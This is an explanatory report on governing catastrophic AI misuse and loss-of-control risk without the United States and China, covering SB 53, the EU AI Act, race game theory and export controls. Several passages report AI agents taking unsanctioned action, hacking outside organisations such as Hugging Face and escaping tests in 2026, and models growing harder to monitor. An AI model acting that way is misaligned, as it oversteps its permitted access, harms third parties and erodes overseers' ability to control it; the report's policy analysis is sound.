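# Can the hard problems of AI oversight be solved without the United States and China?

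## The two leading states and the risks in question

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI models. Other governments have passed laws about these models, set up bodies to test them and proposed treaties to limit them, but few of those governments have direct authority over the companies that train them. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether such efforts can prevent the most serious harms if the United States, China or both do not take part.

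Events in 2026 made the disagreement more pressing. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two leading AI companies each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). AI agents are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI during the year, and Britain proposed an international compact. In December the US federal government still relied largely on voluntary promises from six companies.

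### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", so California's law, discussed below, uses a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The law covers a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it.

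A middle power is a state or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market, rule-maker or supplier. Usage varies. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) applies the term to advanced economies, with the G20 minus the United States and China as a shorthand. Schwab and colleagues define it by a country's position in the industry rather than its wealth, so they can include Kenya and Nigeria, where officials are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. They count a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if, by published estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a model above California's threshold by 30 July 2026.

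The hard problems of oversight are two dangers, catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example through biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intent and people can no longer correct or stop them. Unlike misuse, it does not require anyone to intend harm, and it could begin when a careful company gives an AI system an ordinary task.

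An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can refuse a customer, watch for abuse or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up all three powers when it publishes the model.

### Why these risks differ from privacy or consumer protection

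A data-protection authority can fine a company that handles its residents' data, order it to change its service, or shut it out of the market. Each of these steps protects the residents whatever other countries do. Much of consumer protection works the same way, because the harm and the company's local business are both within the regulator's jurisdiction.

A country can't protect itself from catastrophic misuse just by banning a dangerous model from its market, because someone on another continent could still use the model to help make a pathogen. Schwab and colleagues trace the problem to training, which establishes capabilities that every product built on the model inherits. Because one model serves many purposes, a regulator who inspects a single product may never see the dangerous capability. The developer also chooses the safeguards, the customers and whether to publish the weights,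 which nobody can recall once they are published.

The decisive moment for loss of control may come even earlier. The agents in the July 2026 accounts misbehaved during testing. A regulator whose power begins when a product goes on sale has no authority over a model that its developer is still testing or using only internally.

The contrast can be overstated. A hospital network that patches its software is safer from AI-assisted attacks wherever the attacker's model came from, and AI Frontiers holds that countries without frontier developers matter greatly to how AI affects people's lives. But such defences only limit the damage from a dangerous model and do not affect whether a company trains or releases one. The claim that both leading states must take part therefore usually rests on a weakest-link argument, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant.

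### How concentrated development is

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's estimate that private AI investment in the United States was nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so the true ratio is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Computing capacity is harder to compare across countries, but spending on it gives a rough idea. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The European Commission's July 2026 tender for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, includes up to €10 billion of public money, and the Commission aims to attract at least €20 billion more from investors. Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and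 organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 advanced Nvidia processors, which makes it subject to American export rules. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply equipment and materials that American chipmaking needs, which gives them leverage over the industry but does not give them a frontier developer of their own.

The gap between the two leaders is smaller in the number of models released. South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, figures that Brookings also reports. "Notable" is a loose category, and Brookings notes that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

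American companies' closed models top the rankings, while the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, is Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

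Other measurements put the lag higher. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer delay for hacking ability, which bears more directly on misuse. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some models probably do better on public questions because they were trained on them or on similar questions. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a given score internally well before they release anything, which would make the real lag longer. Even so, all of these estimates put less than a year between a capability that a company keeps behind its own controls and a downloadable equivalent that nobody can recall.

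The two-country picture has exceptions, though none yet overturns it. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as boundary cases because both companies' estimated computation falls below California's threshold. According to Brookings, Mistral increasingly depends on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft as a financier and customer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. Any of these countries could host a frontier developer in a few years, which would weaken the case that only the United States and China are needed.

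### What the United States requires at home

The main binding rules on catastrophic AI risk in the United States come from California state law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

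SB 53 relies on disclosure and does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a yearly framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that they may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Every three months, or on another schedule they propose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. These risks include the creation of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, according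 to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, so the Act covers both hard problems.

Federal policy has leaned the other way. The White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists a December 2025 executive order directed against state AI laws, though an order cannot by itself repeal a state's statute. Another order, in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the order expressly rules out being read as authority for compulsory licensing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, also examines models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis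 Wright Tremaine (2026).

In September, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord, which The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary standards that includes independent audits. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

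The US government has power over frontier developers even where oversight is voluntary. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. No middle power has shown that it can restrict a frontier developer in a similar way.

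Three proposals in Congress would turn parts of this practice into law, and none had passed by 4 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws standing. They part ways on how much the government does itself:

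- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

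Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. They see its timetable as its main weakness, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. By then, at their present pace, open-weight models would have passed today's best closed ones.

### What China requires at home

China's binding rules treat generative AI mainly as a service to the public. The core text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Article 4 lists what services must not generate, starting with content that threatens state power or national unity. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without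 offering it to the public in mainland China. The Measures therefore do not cover a model that a company runs only internally, whereas SB 53 expressly does.

Later texts address the hard problems more directly but do not impose comparable duties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect from 1 January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025, discusses both loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it is non-binding guidance. At the start of 2026, Beijing had more formal power than Washington over which models reached its own public, and had used it mainly to police content.

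### Three kinds of involvement

"Involving" the United States or China can mean quite different things, and arguments about whether it is necessary often slide between them.

A government can join an agreement in which it accepts commitments to other states, takes part in a common body or helps to enforce common rules. This is the fullest form of direct involvement, and the hardest to obtain from a White House that describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

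The United States can regulate AI at home without signing any international agreement. California's SB 53 may make models safer for people in Nairobi as well as in Los Angeles, but Kenya has no say in the law and no claim if California repeals it. Domestic measures can also work against foreigners, as the directive to Anthropic did when it singled out foreign nationals.

A government can also tolerate foreign rules on its companies. This requires no treaty or statute, and it has worked before. Brookings credits access to the European market with changing how large American technology companies behave. But a government can easily withdraw its tolerance. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out, argues that such rules succeeded while few politicians were paying attention, and that this is no longer so.

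An attempt to govern AI without the United States and China might thus have neither country's signature and still depend on the US government tolerating it, or on a California law. To judge such an attempt, it helps to ask what governments and companies did without the two states, how this changed leading developers' conduct beyond what would have happened anyway, and what it could not affect.

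## The argument that both states must take part

The case for involving both governments rests on four premises:

1. Only a few developers can create the danger, because only they can train frontier models.
2. Nearly all of these developers are in the United States or China.
3. Only a developer's home government can inspect a training run or stop it.
4. Neither government will hold its own developers back while the other lets its developers race.

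If all four are true, an agreement without China leaves Chinese developers free to cause a disaster and gives the US government a reason not to restrain American ones. An agreement without the United States has the same two defects, with the countries reversed.

The figures above on investment and model releases support the claims about how few frontier developers there are and where they work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, starts from both claims and calls the two states the primary actors "whose participation is key to any AI agreement".

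The claim about home governments needs qualifying, because foreign governments also have some power over a developer. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that even states far behind in technology can impose billion-dollar fines on a multinational such as Google. They also note that only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. ASML is Dutch, so the Netherlands has some influence over who can build large computing centres. But a regulator can fine a company only for conduct it discovers, usually after the event, and a ban on chipmaking machines holds back careful and careless developers alike. An official needs legal authority over the company, or over the building that houses its computers, to read the logs of a training run and order the company to stop. A third country could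 gain some of that authority by hosting an American company's data centre, but the company could then train its models elsewhere.

The leading states are unlikely to give such authority to foreigners. The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects the nuclear programmes of regional powers. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager observe that great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive, and expect even more resistance where AI overlaps with hacking. Unlike an artillery shell, a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival has seen it.

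In September 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government wanted to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies slow the rate at which they improve their models, and leaders of other AI companies made similar calls. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering" and that President Trump indicated he was not interested. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The two governments' responses do not show what either would do if the other offered to slow down first.

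Leicht adds that if even one major developer does not cooperate, "we still face almost as much risk". Whether that is right depends on how the efforts of different developers combine.

### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that people's incentives to provide one depend on how their contributions combine, and Scott Barrett later applied the idea to global problems. Suppose n states make efforts q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, and Q is the protection they all receive.

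- With total effort, Q is the sum of the efforts. Cutting greenhouse gases works this way: every country's cuts help, and the rest still get something if one country does nothing.
- With best effort, Q is the largest single effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe.
- With a weakest link, Q is the smallest single effort. Smallpox could return to every country as long as it was still circulating in one.

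Safety research is closest to best effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model, it can publish the method and every developer can use it. The laboratory need not be American or Chinese. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that a state with a technological lead may even share what it knows without getting anything in return, if sharing serves its own interests. However, developers are not obliged to use a published method, and one in a hurry may decide that it would take too long.

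Misuse comes closest to being a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will look for the least guarded model that is capable enough. If four developers refuse such requests and a fifth publishes an equally capable open-weight model, the four refusals achieve little. The comparison fails when the least guarded model is much weaker, because the attacker must then choose between a capable model and a compliant one. A lag of several months between closed and open-weight models therefore provides some protection, but only for those months.

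The overall risk of losing control of AI is more like a sum of each developer's risk than a weakest-link problem. A disaster at any one company could harm everyone, but each developer's work adds a separate chance of one happening.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each of five developers, three American and two Chinese, has an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance that all five avoid a disaster in a given year is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. The table shows how that chance changes if some of the developers halve their risk to 1%.

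| Developers that halve their risk | Chance of disaster in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 64% |
| The two Chinese | 7.8% | 55% |
| The three American | 6.8% | 51% |
| All five | 4.9% | 39% |

A treaty that binds none of the five developers leaves the chance at 9.6%, unless it changes their conduct indirectly. Rules for only the three American developers achieve about three-fifths as much as rules for all five. On these assumptions, a government that regulates only its own developers still does a great deal of good, and the claim that one defector leaves almost all the risk in place is exaggerated.

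Leicht's claim becomes accurate if the defector is much more dangerous than the others. Suppose that one developer, of either nationality, has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year, while the other four stay at 2%. The yearly chance that at least one of the five causes a disaster is then about 26%, and it falls only to about 23% if the four careful developers halve their risk. The case for universal participation is therefore strongest if the developers outside the rules are the most reckless.

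The assumption of independence may also be wrong. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the one at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, though less severe, have happened across the industry. Because developers use similar methods, the same flaw could appear in several of their models, and one repair could then help all of them.

A more serious simplification is the assumption that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the American three halve their risk but lose time by doing so, and the two Chinese developers respond by taking less care, which doubles their own risk to 4%. The joint chance rises to 10.6%, which is worse than having no rules. The American effort does net harm once the Chinese developers' risk passes about 3.5% each. The argument therefore depends more on the claim that neither state will hold back alone than on the number of developers on each side.

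### Why a state might refuse to hold back alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each state sabotages the other. If Root's game describes the two states well, neither can rely on the other's promise to cooperate unless breaking it carries a penalty.

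In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject this description for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all important cognitive tasks. They consider the race a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. The first row of payoffs below is theirs, and the second changes one number to produce a prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

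| | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 10 each | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 each | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

The two games differ only in what a state gains by racing while its rival holds back. If that is worth 12, racing is always the better choice. If it is worth 2, the choice depends on how much the state trusts its rival to hold back. If the state puts the probability of that at p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. The state should hold back whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

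This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that verification, or checking that the other party keeps an agreement, could work even if it is far from perfect. But the 11% depends on payoffs they chose for illustration. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would have reason to hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

They put such a low value on winning alone because of an assumption that advocates of racing themselves make, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. A rival that saw this coming would have good reason to steal the technology or attack the data centres before the project finished. If the developers lost control of a system that could overpower the world's armies, they would be in as much danger as anyone else. Even if they kept control, a handful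 of people would hold enough power to overthrow their own government.

This reasoning can persuade only governments that share its premises, which Katzke and Futerman openly assume without argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes that and doubts the risk of losing control would put the value of winning alone well above 10, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

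Even a leader who takes the risk seriously may decide to build superintelligence. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards a Chinese success as no better than extinction, so it decides to build because that carries the lower risk.

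The trust dilemma is also narrow in scope. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian systems are nearly indistinguishable and inspections would reveal too many secrets. They are hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, because it would need enormous, visible data centres and no economy depends on it yet. Their model therefore gives more hope of preventing loss of control than of preventing misuse, which could involve much more ordinary AI systems.

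In both games, the best reply to a racing rival is to race, which supports the claim that neither state will hold back alone. The games differ on how hard it would be to get both states to stop. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests testing any proposed agreement by asking how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning. The smaller that advantage, and the more the agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more stable the agreement should be.

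Real governments can also race more or less carefully. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, build a formal model in which states trade the safety of a military technology against performance in the race, and a disaster harms all of them. They call a race more decisive if a small lead in performance brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. Emery-Xu summarises three results:

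- More decisive races are usually more dangerous.
- States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, and compete less. They may also find that they are close, and cut safety drastically in order to win. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive.
- The more the eventual loser's conduct affects safety, relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race.

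The result about the loser is a reason to include China even while it is behind, because a state that never catches up can still cause the disaster. The result about information may count against transparency. The two countries' best public models are months apart, and if both governments think a small lead could decide who wins, knowing the exact gap might make them less careful.

Some models do allow a bargain that holds without an outside enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side then has its own reasons to keep the bargain. But when the rewards of leading are high, the bargain holds only if the gap between the two states falls within a middle range.

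Simulation games have produced similar lessons. In most of the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), states raced each other through their companies. Prospects were best when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and eventually signed treaties with strict verification. Such games mainly show what their players find plausible, so they add only a little to the evidence from the formal models.

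Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager know of no clear case in which great powers agreed to limit work on a potent military technology that had no ready substitute. If they are right, those who argue that both states must take part are asking for something that great powers have never done.

### Whether one state and its allies would be enough

Some people accept that frontier AI development must be governed but deny that China has to agree. In the best-known version of this view, Amodei called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a passage that Katzke and Futerman criticise. Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead, and that they can because American and allied companies have far more computing power, an advantage that US export controls protect. In June 2026 Amodei proposed an alliance of democracies with controlled supply chains, a plan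 The Decoder described as Cold War logic.

The argument has some force. If American companies are far enough ahead, the most dangerous models will be theirs for some time, and the US government can regulate them without any other country's agreement. *America First* goes further, claiming that only one country can produce a frontier model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, each month the United States held back would shorten its lead by less than a month, and it could hold back for longer than the present gap suggests.

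Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, as Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* He also writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Estimates of the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which are Chinese, range from about three to ten months. Democracies cannot gain a year or two from a lead of that size unless the lead grows or China slows down as well.

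Export controls are supposed to widen the American lead, but they have gaps. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent chip smuggling and loopholes suggest vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology have reached China. A wider lead would also be dangerous. Bauschard points out that an overwhelming American advantage could make Beijing think it is running out of time, and cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that China might then act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that AI may escape human control while treating it, when he discusses China, as an obedient instrument of states.

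Rendall and colleagues see no sign so far that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. They recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and through cooperation, and avoid provoking the race it fears. If they are right, the claim that neither state will hold back alone is too strong, at least for now. The United States could then hold back first at modest risk, and the worked example suggests that this alone would remove much of the danger.

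Amodei no longer proposes to leave China out. The last step of his September plan is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he asks the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he still rejects a halt to development. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from controls that hold them back, which is a reason to examine the proposal closely but does not make it wrong.

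China would probably not accept such terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual one. In Salib's view, then, China's consent is necessary, and the United States would have to make concessions or apply pressure to get it.

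A coalition of democracies would at best make China's signature unnecessary. It would not help governments that want to proceed without the United States, because the United States would hold almost all of the coalition's power over frontier developers.

### Whether two states are too few

The opposite objection is that capability spreads, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would soon fail to cover most of the people who could do harm. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far more toxic. Someone would still have to make the substance and deliver it. But the search did not require a frontier developer, which casts doubt on the claim that only a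 few companies can create the danger.

Frontier models also spread, though by different routes. Software and data are easy to copy and steal. Training a model takes vastly more computing power than running it. In 2024, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager put the cost of training at around $100 million and that of a single use at as little as a few cents. Many more people can therefore operate a dangerous model than could build one, and an open-weight release makes the model available to all of them.

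Supporters of a two-state agreement can reply that the most capable models still come first from a few companies. If both governments stopped those companies from publishing dangerous models and made them guard against theft, fewer such models could spread. The governments could also use controls on the chip supply chain, although some of these controls would require help from allied countries. Development may also become more concentrated. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager suggest that a company with a transformative system could use it to make further discoveries and increase its lead over competitors, which would make latecomers less of a threat.

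The reply is more convincing for future models than for those whose weights are already public. It also depends on training remaining expensive and easy to detect. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run across many sites or to get the same result with much less computing power. Developers in other countries could then build such models themselves, and an agreement between the United States and China would no longer cover nearly all of the danger.

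For now, the spread of capability is a reason to add parties to an agreement between the United States and China, but both are still needed. It may also give the two states a reason to cooperate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* lists cross-border risks, such as the use of technology by international criminal groups, among those that rivals have reason to manage together because neither can manage them alone. A government that refuses to slow its own companies for a rival's sake may still want to keep those companies' most dangerous models away from criminals.

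## The EU AI Act and other rules made outside the two states

No company based in the European Union is known to have trained a model above California's threshold. But since 2 August 2026 the EU has had the legal power to inspect American and Chinese models, order their withdrawal from its market and fine their developers. If any government can oversee frontier developers from outside, it is probably the EU. Its main law for this is the AI Act, passed in 2024, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

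### How the Act reaches a foreign developer

Developers must comply with the Act to enter the European market. Under *Article 2*, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the provider is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model has been placed on the market once people in the EU can get it through an online interface, a cloud service, a download or a product that contains it. A model that a company uses only internally also qualifies if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU before launching a model there.

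The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the Act presumes, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, so this duty can arise before anyone outside the company has used the model.

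Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking their safeguards. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and tampering. The Act exempts developers of smaller open-weight models from some paperwork, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. On paper, a Chinese company that offers a large open-weight model for download in Europe has the same safety duties as OpenAI. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

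The EU goes further than California's SB 53, which relies on disclosure. The EU requires developers to test models and reduce their risks, and gives a regulator the power to judge whether they have done enough.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act only outlines these duties. The Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, gives the details in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

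Most of the leading American developers signed the Code. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Cohere. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act still binds Meta, as Euronews (2025) noted when the first 26 signatories joined.

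No major Chinese developer is on the list. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are missing, as is Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model. The Code therefore covers most of the leading developers of closed models but not the Chinese companies that release open-weight ones. This is a serious gap because the risk of misuse depends heavily on whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

It is harder to tell what the signatories changed, but the clearest effect so far is on reporting. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which covers the first use of the EU's enforcement powers, reports that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act when its agents hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the Commission documents about their incidents before it formally demanded any. Neither step shows that a company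 trained a model differently or held one back because of the Code. In November 2026 the Commission was still asking the two companies how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents.

SB 53 overlaps with the Code and covers many of the same companies, which makes it even harder to tell why a developer acted as it did. The companies signed the Code about two months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, but anything a developer did after January 2026 could be due to either, or to neither.

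### What the Commission can do to a developer

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can increase the pressure in stages. The Commission's online edition of the Act sets them out:

1. Under *Article 91*, it can formally request information. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate the model if those answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
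3. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with certain duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments of its own, which the Commission can then make binding.
4. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

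The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could face a fine of up to €600 million. A company that believes it is in a decisive race might be willing to pay that. An order to withdraw its model from Europe would probably worry it more, because the company would lose customers to competitors as well as money.

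These powers weaken the claim that only a home government can inspect a developer. A European official can demand a model's source code and test the model directly, which the US government does only by voluntary agreement. But Articles 92 and 93 do not mention stopping a training run or entering a data centre. The power to recall a model also has little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

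The EU must also be able to check what developers tell it. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society and other civil society groups warned European leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to develop ways to verify, for instance, how much computation a company used and what its tests found.

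### The first enforcement case

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name them. The subjects of the requests included security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

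Within days, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations during tests that summer. The two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. In November it asked how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

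Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It had therefore taken only the first step open to it and had not accused either company of breaking the law.

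An investigation would face a legal difficulty because the incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test. He considers it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

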